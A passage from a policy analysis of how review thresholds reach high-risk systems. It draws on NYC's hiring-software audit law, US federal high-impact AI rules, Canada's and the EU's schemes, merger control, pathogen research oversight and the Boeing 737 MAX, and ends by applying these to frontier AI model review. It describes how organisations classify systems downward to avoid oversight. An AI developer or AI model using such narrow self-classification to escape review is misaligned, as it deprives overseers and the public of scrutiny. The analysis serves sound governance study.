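| EU, high-risk AI | The provider | A sensitive use on the Act's list, or a safety role in a regulated product | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | The Article 6(3) exemption |

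### New York's test for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's judgement. Under the city's rules, software meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in choosing candidates, work experience 40% and a written test 20%. The score does not outweigh every other factor, so the law does not apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule people's decisions. If the employer moves one percentage point from experience to the score, the law applies, even though the software and its effect on candidates have hardly changed. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that two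 employers could use identical models and have different legal duties. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* advises that the law does not cover employers as long as human managers play the predominant role.

A covered employer must pay an independent auditor to compare how the software treats candidates of different sexes and races. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this is a rule of thumb, not a legal limit.

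Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that, under the city's guidance, employers need not act on an audit's result. An employer could therefore publish a very poor result and keep using the software without breaking this law, although the result might help rejected candidates sue under other laws.

That possibility gives employers a reason not to publish. The fine for one continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. In the declaration model described earlier, the risk of such a case is part of the cost of declaring, so declaring can easily cost more than the expected cost of not declaring.

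### What 155 students found

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the documents the law requires. Each student looked through employers' websites and job listings as a candidate might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

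When outsiders cannot find an employer's audit, they cannot tell whether the employer is complying with the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law did not cover its software, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 wrote that the law did not apply to them. One used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York City. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

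The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of covered software and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with two groups below 0.8 before the students began their search. The researchers could not establish why, and the employer might have stopped using the software in New York.

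Gerchick and colleagues later found 116 published audits, covering about 2% of the 500 largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found more than 98% of those companies used software to track job applications. Much of that software may not score or reject applicants, in which case the gap overstates how many companies avoided the law. Gerchick and colleagues also found many tools could have fallen below 0.8 if the audits had included applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

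Pooling data can also hide unequal treatment. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for not distinguishing between ratios for a single job and ratios for many jobs combined. In an invented case, an employer fills two kinds of job, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. The software advances 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The lower ratio is 0.6 for each job, but across both jobs 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, so the combined ratio is 1. An employer could meet the audit requirement with that figure while discriminating in both jobs.

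### The city's enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints but received very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The city told one caller to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law.

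The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies published the results. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department seldom asked the city's technology office for help in judging whether software was covered.

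All 32 companies had already published an audit, because the department took their names from lists compiled by researchers and civil liberties campaigners (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The comparison is good evidence that the city missed faults in published audits. But it cannot show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't, and those employers are the more serious worry.

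The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. But because it relied on complaints, and few people complained, it would have seen little evidence even if violations were common. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had found.

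Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's early work has also covered prices and subscriptions, so the department must divide its attention between those issues and hiring software.

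### High-impact AI in the US government

The US government's rules come closer to a gate, because an agency must stop using a system that does not comply. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a use of AI as high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision.

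The memo lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as controlling traffic or diagnosing patients. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer. That officer can reverse the finding at any time and must show it to OMB on request.

For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal where appropriate. Someone who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, but this person works for the same agency. An official then signs to accept the risk.

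Agencies can avoid some or all of these requirements. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer approves them. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memo does not cover national security systems, and the public inventory of government AI leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Some of the government's most dangerous uses of AI may therefore be neither covered by the rules nor listed in the inventory.

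Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, or 12.3%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, including software that summarises patients' clinical data. The Justice Department had 114 and the Department of Homeland Security 55. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its 447 uses as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a third-party reconstruction of the official data.

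Agencies also listed 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. They therefore considered at least 555 uses for the label and ruled out about a fifth. In *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision at all.

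The Biden administration's broader test had covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and the 32 included software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency gave the "principal basis" test as its reason. Eight other uses gained the label, including some in medical diagnosis.

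Agencies kept the label on about 85% of the matched uses, so they did not use the new definition to remove most uses from the category. But the figures also show a weakness in the trigger, because a tool that sets the order in which an FBI agent reads threats can greatly affect safety, even if the agent makes every later decision.

### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using their high-impact systems. Around that time, Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about safeguards. Of the 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics counted 45 with completed testing before deployment and 82 with testing in progress. Agencies had reported nothing for the other 318. Only 16 uses had an established appeal process.

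An agency may have done the work even if it left an entry blank, and some of the 445 uses were still in development, so agencies might not have finished testing them. The Department of Veterans Affairs later filled in the missing entries for its 90 high-impact uses in operation. Because agencies report on themselves, a completed entry does not prove that the testing was good.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their responses varied widely:

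- Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of operation, either retiring them or returning them to an earlier stage.
- The State Department retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot. Its other two still had no published information about appeals.
- The Labor Department reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short, without giving a number.
- The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two uses at a national laboratory, both of them Microsoft Copilot products. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same for a system that manages records.
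- NASA kept its one high-impact use, although it had not finished an independent review or its plans for monitoring.

Removing Copilot's high-impact label may have been a correction rather than evasion, since Copilot is general office software. The timing matters, though, because the change ended the agency's duty to apply the safeguards just as the deadline arrived.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had neither published an updated inventory nor answered FedScoop's questions. Justice and Homeland Security together had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. One of those uses is Mobile Fortify, an app officers use to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. Homeland Security had been working under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it had had a year's notice.

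Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Given how many entries were blank, it seems more likely that many agencies went without waivers because nobody enforced the deadline than because they met the requirements.

Under the Biden administration's rules, agencies had instead asked for more time, and OMB granted year-long extensions for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. Agencies most often wanted extensions for independent evaluations, impact assessments and work to reduce emerging risks, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. These are among the checks most likely to find a serious fault. OMB also considered whether switching off a system would interrupt critical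 services, which is sensible but makes a system harder to stop once an agency depends on it.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, adopted in 2019, uses four levels instead of a single threshold. Before a federal department uses software to make or support decisions about people or businesses, it completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers produce a score that determines the level. The table gives the main requirements in the original directive.

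| Level | Score | Expected effects | Peer review | Approval to operate | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | No special approval | Software may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one form | No special approval | Software may |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one form | The department's deputy head | A person |
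| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | At least two forms | The Treasury Board | A person |

The peer reviewers can be government experts, academics or contractors, among others. The Treasury Board is a committee of ministers, so a Level IV system needs permission from outside the department that wants to use it. Neither New York's law nor the US rules require this kind of outside approval.

But the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and the tool deducts 15% from a system's impact score if its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk. A system with an impact score of 58% would then fall from Level III to Level II, and would no longer need the deputy head's approval or a person to make the final decision. The deduction encourages departments to adopt safeguards, but it also gives them a reason to describe those safeguards generously when a system is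 just above a boundary.

Departments publish their completed assessments. Counting these by level would show how departments scored the systems, but it would leave out any system that never went through the questionnaire. A lack of Level IV assessments could mean that departments avoid such systems, score them too low or do not assess them. The original directive also excluded national security systems and software that departments had bought or built before April 2020.

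### The EU's high-risk category and its exemption

The AI Act's high-risk category is separate from its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It covers AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as machinery, and AI for listed uses in areas including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, decides whether the system is high-risk.

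Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also complete a conformity assessment before selling the systems, but for most of the listed uses they carry it out themselves, without an outside body.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for a later assessment. The provider must document its reasons before selling the system and give them to the authorities on request.

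The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance at work, so software that ranks job candidates would normally stay in the high-risk category, however much weight the employer gives its score. This avoids much of the gap in New York's law. The provider classifies the system, so two employers with the same software would also normally start with the same classification.

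Companies may still find the category hard to apply. In 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 AI systems under a draft of the Act (*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*). It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. If providers treated every unclear system as not high-risk, more than two-thirds of the systems that might be high-risk would escape the rules.

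That study gives only an early estimate. It appeared before legislators agreed on the final wording of Article 6(3), and its 106 systems were not a random sample of those on the market. It also measured uncertainty about the law rather than attempts to avoid it.

There is no compliance record to replace the estimate yet because the duties have not started. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* gives 2 August 2026 as the date they were expected to reach hiring software. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect a week before that date and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that July in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They generally won't apply to systems already on the market when they start, unless a system's design later changes significantly.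 The delay gives companies more time to launch systems that may never need the full review.

### Why so few systems come up for review

If there are few high-risk reviews, it could be because few high-risk systems exist, because organisations classified them as lower risk, or because organisations ignored the rule. New York's published audits are not enough to tell which explanation is right. In the invented figures below, each explanation produces the 5% publication rate that Wright and colleagues observed.

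| Explanation | Employers using screening software | Of those, treat it as covered | Of those, publish an audit | Share of all employers that publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few systems exist | 5% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Classified downwards | 50% | 10% | 100% | 5% |
| Rule ignored | 50% | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The first explanation is probably incomplete, because surveys suggest that AI is common in recruitment, and auditors described clients who did not publish their audits of covered software. Statements by 23 employers that the law did not apply point towards the second explanation, but some of those employers may have had no covered software. The city could distinguish between the explanations by inspecting a random sample of employers that had published nothing.

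The US inventory is more informative because agencies must also list uses that they consider low-impact. Outsiders can see that agencies downgraded 32 uses and decided that another 110, presumed to be high-impact, were not. They can also see what kind of system each was and which high-impact uses lack information about safeguards. Among the disclosed uses, incomplete compliance therefore looks like a larger problem than downward classification, but the inventory cannot show how many uses agencies left out.

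Even with this detail, it can be hard to tell whether a low count is reasonable. Health and Human Services reported 89 uses in health and medical services but only two high-impact uses of any kind. Veterans Affairs reported 166 health and medical uses and 215 high-impact uses overall. Some difference is natural because Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, while much of Health and Human Services' work is research and administration. But a gap this large suggests that the two departments interpret the definition of high-impact differently, and someone would have to examine the individual systems to learn which department applies it more accurately.

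Few records connect a review to a system that an organisation stopped or redesigned. Among the federal agencies that gave numbers, FedScoop identified five high-impact uses that were no longer operating or had ended as pilots, about 1% of the 445. A review may not have found a fault in any of them, since an agency might retire a little-used system to avoid the paperwork. The inventory's entries on safeguards record whether an agency tested or assessed a system, but not what it changed afterwards.

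In New York, the clearest change came from employers that avoided review. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using hiring software because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. Dropping the software could protect candidates if it was biased. But an employer that drops it before an audit never learns whether it was, and nobody has to measure the bias of the recruiters who take over.

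## What have review thresholds done in other fields?

Records from hiring and government show how organisations classify systems under a fixed rule, but not what happens when the rule changes. US merger control provides evidence of that, because a 2001 amendment abruptly exempted many deals from review. Pathogen research and aviation show different problems. Very few US research projects on dangerous pathogens reached the special review designed for them. Boeing judged early on that a flight-control system on its 737 MAX posed a limited hazard, then made the system more powerful.

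### Mergers below the reporting threshold

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait before completing it. Before the act, rivals could merge quietly and combine their operations so thoroughly that separating them became impractical. Whether companies must notify the agencies depends mainly on the size of the deal. The same competition law applies to smaller deals, but the agencies have to find those without notice.

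*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* reports that an amendment to the act raised the minimum threshold for reporting mergers from $15 million to $50 million. Legislators had always assumed that only very large mergers could do enough harm to merit scrutiny.

The economist Thomas Wollmann (2019) tested that assumption in *Stealth Consolidation*. He compared newly exempt deals with deals large enough to need reporting both before and after 2001. He also compared mergers between direct competitors with other mergers, which are less likely to harm competition. A change in the economy should have affected large deals too. If mergers between competitors rose only among the newly exempt deals, the exemption was the likely cause.

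The table shows yearly averages for 1994–2000 and 2002–2011 from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). The last row divides investigations by mergers.

| | Newly exempt, before | Newly exempt, after | Always reportable, before | Always reportable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Share investigated | 7.5% | 0.8% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

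Investigations of newly exempt deals fell by more than 90%. Wollmann estimated some of the investigation counts by doubling the Justice Department's figure, because he had none for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the fall is too large for this to matter much.

Companies also changed their behaviour. The total number of newly exempt deals fell after the boom of the late 1990s, but there were about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than expected from the comparison groups. Before 2001, the agencies had blocked only about 13 mergers of any size in a typical year, although they restructured many more. Wollmann concludes that nearly all of the increase came from companies responding to the lighter scrutiny. The review's main effect had therefore been to deter companies from proposing deals, which a count of reviewed cases with changed outcomes would have missed.

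Companies also became more secretive. An announcement can alert the authorities to an exempt deal, so the parties have a reason to say little. Between 2001 and 2011, deals with undisclosed prices rose by nearly 50% relative to other deals, according to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*.

This evidence doesn't prove that the extra mergers did harm, as Stapp (2019) pointed out in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger*, partly answers this objection. A dialysis market may contain just two clinics, each worth $3 million to $5 million, so a tiny deal can create a local monopoly. The study examined about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of which were reportable. After deals exempt from reporting that greatly increased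 local concentration, patients' survival rate fell by two percentage points from 86%, and their hospitalisation rate rose by four points from 64%.

### Drug companies and the reporting threshold

*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2019) studied pharmaceutical companies that buy competing drug projects to shut them down. Acquired projects were less likely to be developed further if they overlapped with the buyer's own products, especially if the buyer faced little competition or its patent had many years left. The paper conservatively estimated that about 6% of the acquisitions in its sample were of this kind, and these occurred disproportionately just below the threshold for antitrust scrutiny.

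The law forbids companies from manipulating a deal's value to avoid notification. But a buyer can favour targets already cheap enough to escape review, and an unfinished drug is often cheap. So the clustering does not prove that companies broke the law, though it is hard to explain if they were indifferent to review.

The evidence on prices is similar. *Mergers that Matter* (Feng, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) examined acquisitions of patented drugs between 2007 and 2019. Deals below the disclosure threshold raised net prices by an average of 60%. The rise after the other deals was small and not statistically significant.

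In both industries, some of the most harmful deals were small. The specialised biology model mentioned earlier could be a similar case in AI if it needed little computing power. Raising a compute threshold to spare minor developers could exempt such a model and encourage companies to build more like it.

Merger review is an imperfect comparison for AI review, because a merger's price is written in a contract, while regulators have to judge how dangerous a model is. But a government is unlikely to overlook the public launch of a leading AI model, whereas thousands of small mergers attract no attention. Secrecy is a greater concern for models that companies use only internally.

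A review threshold can be easy to measure but based on the wrong quantity. Whether a merger must be reported depends partly on the book value of the target's assets, and accounting rules leave most intangible capital out of that value. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, found that thousands of acquisitions go unreported because of this omission. Training compute is also easy to measure but can miss what makes a model dangerous.

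### Do exemptions free reviewers for serious cases?

The main argument for a threshold is that it lets reviewers concentrate on the cases that matter. The 2001 amendment removed about 1,700 notifications a year, but the share of larger deals that the agencies investigated rose only from 18.6% to 19.7%, and the number of those investigations fell. Wollmann's figures do not show whether the investigations became more thorough, so the agencies may have spent the time saved on closer review.

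There is better evidence that reviewers handle the cases they receive well. Among reported dialysis deals, the FTC almost never intervened when a deal barely changed local concentration, but it forced the buyer to sell clinics in close to 90% of the deals that would have left a market highly concentrated. It forced sales in almost none of the exempt deals, even when a merger created a monopoly. In the formula for reach, c was high for the most harmful reported deals, and the exemption mainly reduced s.

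Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger in the period would have brought benefits of about $2.1 billion and cost the government $10 million, partly because companies would not have attempted many of the harmful deals. The estimate depends on a model of how clinics and the FTC would have behaved, but benefits a tenth as large would still far exceed the cost to the government. It leaves out the companies' own compliance costs, which Wollmann thinks a simpler form for small deals could keep low.

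Dialysis mergers may be unusually easy to review, because officials can calculate market shares from patient numbers. Reviewing an AI model takes rarer skills and more time, so having to review many minor cases could do more damage. The merger evidence supports selective review, but not the assumption that cases below the threshold are harmless. In the 2020 fiscal year, the agencies investigated about 8.4% of deals up to $50 million above the threshold, according to *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*. Some deals just below it presumably deserved investigation too.

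### Research on enhanced pathogens

In 2012, two research teams published experiments showing how to make a dangerous bird flu virus spread between mammals. Such work can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an accident or theft could start one. In 2014, the US government paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. In 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a special review.

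A proposal for HHS funding triggered review if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably in people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had made it more transmissible or more virulent. The rule excluded naturally occurring pathogens, surveillance work and activities associated with making vaccines.

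The agency considering a grant screened the proposal. If it decided the proposal met the definition, it referred it to a group of specialists from across HHS, who weighed the risks and benefits and made a recommendation. The group could review only what an agency referred, and the agency did not have to follow its advice.

The group had received three proposals by September 2022, more than four years after the review began, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. All three concerned influenza and came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two were projects from 2013 that the pause had interrupted, and the group allowed them to continue. It found the third acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that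 did not involve enhanced pathogens.

One of the three HHS reviews was followed by a substantial change. If those three were the only high-risk proposals, a third of all high-risk proposals changed substantially after review, but if there were 30, only about 3% did. Nobody can say which figure is closer, because HHS had no assurance that agencies were referring every proposal they should.

GAO traced this uncertainty to the words "reasonably anticipated", which HHS had never defined. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. A project with a 30% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen would not qualify for review under either reading, although most people would consider that chance alarming. NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

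GAO also criticised HHS for not disclosing the reviewers' qualifications or how they applied their criteria. HHS replied that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in such research and that unfunded proposals contained confidential ideas. GAO accepted these concerns but thought HHS could publish more without naming anyone. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) reported that HHS's inspector general had separately called for NIH to improve its oversight.

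The government had meanwhile asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to evaluate the policy (NSABB, 2023). The board concluded that the definition was too narrow. Because the policy required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, it could miss an experiment that made a moderately dangerous pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The board also recommended ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

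Reason (2025) argues that the HHS group should have reviewed NIH-funded coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology but never did. NIH maintained that the work did not meet the definition. Because NIH also decided what to refer, its interpretation of the definition determined whether the group reviewed the work, with no outside check.

### The pathogen policy of July 2026

A broader policy issued in 2024 was meant to replace the 2017 review, but the government soon withdrew it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now sets the rules. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that is likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and that could seriously harm society as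 a result. Research that might produce one of these outcomes can receive funding only after a single government-wide body has reviewed it.

The new policy addresses several of the old weaknesses. A project needs review if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a dangerous outcome, so a 30% chance would clearly count. Researchers must state in writing whether their project qualifies, their institution must certify the answer, and the funding agency must look for qualifying projects they missed. The review body must name its members. It may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements that a project does not qualify. After a false statement, a researcher or institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

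The declaration model described earlier suggests how much the audits could matter. Suppose declaring a project would cost a researcher that project, worth one year's funding, while being caught in a false statement by an audit would cost five years' funding. With a 25% chance of exposure, not declaring has an expected cost of 1.25 years' funding, so declaring is cheaper. If the review body audited only 10% of statements, that expected cost would fall to half a year's funding, and not declaring would be cheaper. The policy allows audits but does not require any particular number.

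The wording of the new US rules on risky pathogen research remains contentious. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the broad definitions could impede work on infectious disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some supporters of stricter rules fear that vague language will cause confusion (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, 2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding which research counts as dangerous.

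There is no record yet of how well the policy works. Agencies had until mid-October to set up the review body and until mid-November to publish guidance. Projects that NIH had already flagged stay paused until both are in place, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

AI developers face the same temptation to interpret an unclear trigger narrowly, as OpenAI did with long-range autonomy. But the government pays for much pathogen research, so it can stop a project by withholding money. It lacks that control over most AI development, since the leading AI companies rely on investors and customers. Funding matters within pathogen research too, because the new policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures. The policy also leaves out most purely computational work, including using software to design new biological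 agents, until someone proposes to make the result in a laboratory.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. False sensor readings activated MCAS before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

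Unlike the AI companies, Boeing needed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify its aircraft before it could sell them. But how closely anyone examines a particular system depends on how bad its failure would be.

| Hazard category | Effect of a failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
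| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Usually the loss of the aircraft and many deaths | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. According to Indonesia's final accident report, published in October 2019, this meant Boeing did not have to carry out the more rigorous analyses required for the two higher categories, which trace how individual faults could lead to a failure. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A sensor that gave a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours would just meet the target for the major category, but its error rate would be 100 times too high for the hazardous category.

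Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counteract it with the normal controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without reproducing the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the multiple alarms that the crews faced in both accidents. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic.

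MCAS also became more powerful during development. The original design worked only at high speed, needed both a high nose angle and strong acceleration forces to activate, and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the acceleration condition, so a single faulty sensor could activate the system. If the false reading continued, MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected the stabiliser.

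Boeing kept the "major" classification. The FAA later explained publicly that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it had not affected the most critical phase of flight. This reasoning was based more on the size of a single control movement than on the effect of repeated movements on a crew already dealing with several alarms. It looked plausible because an aircraft needs larger control movements at low speed.

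Some of the people who needed to know about the change were also unaware of it. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had found in October 2019 that Boeing's submissions did not present MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

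The FAA delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, so Boeing did part of its own regulator's screening. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing also admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA's training requirements group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

Even after the first crash, the FAA did not use its full powers. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after the second crash, and lifted the order in November 2020. By then Boeing had redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once for each high-angle event.

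The FAA did require a safety review, but the protection it gave depended on an early classification by the company seeking approval. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if it reviewed a model as a chat assistant and later let the same model run commands on a company's servers. An error could then do far more damage, so the original review would no longer be enough.

Aircraft certification also has advantages that AI review lacks. Engineers have decades of data on how often sensors fail and can state an acceptable failure rate per flight hour. Nobody can yet calculate such a rate for a model's dangerous behaviour, which may vary with the user's instructions. Investigators of the 737 MAX crashes also had flight recorders, wreckage and legal powers to obtain Boeing's documents. People studied the 737 MAX because it failed, and commercial flying is very safe overall, so the crashes show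 how a strong review system can miss a hazard but not how often this happens.

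## Which design features decide whether review reaches high-risk releases?

The Federal Aviation Administration could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but that power helped little once Boeing had rated the flight-control system as a limited hazard. Threshold-based review of AI can fail in the same way. Reach is the product of three probabilities, so review fails if screening misses the dangerous system or the company can ignore the reviewer, however well the other steps work. Seven design features explain much of the difference between the cases described so far.

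### Who classifies the system

People who want a project to go ahead tend to interpret unclear evidence in its favour, so having someone else classify the release raises s, the chance that screening flags a high-risk release.

In US merger control, the antitrust agencies choose which reported deals to investigate, and they picked nearly a fifth of the larger ones. Reviewers of pathogen research relied on a funding agency to send them proposals, and they received only three in more than four years.

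AI developers mostly classify their own models, sometimes on thin evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 judgement about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

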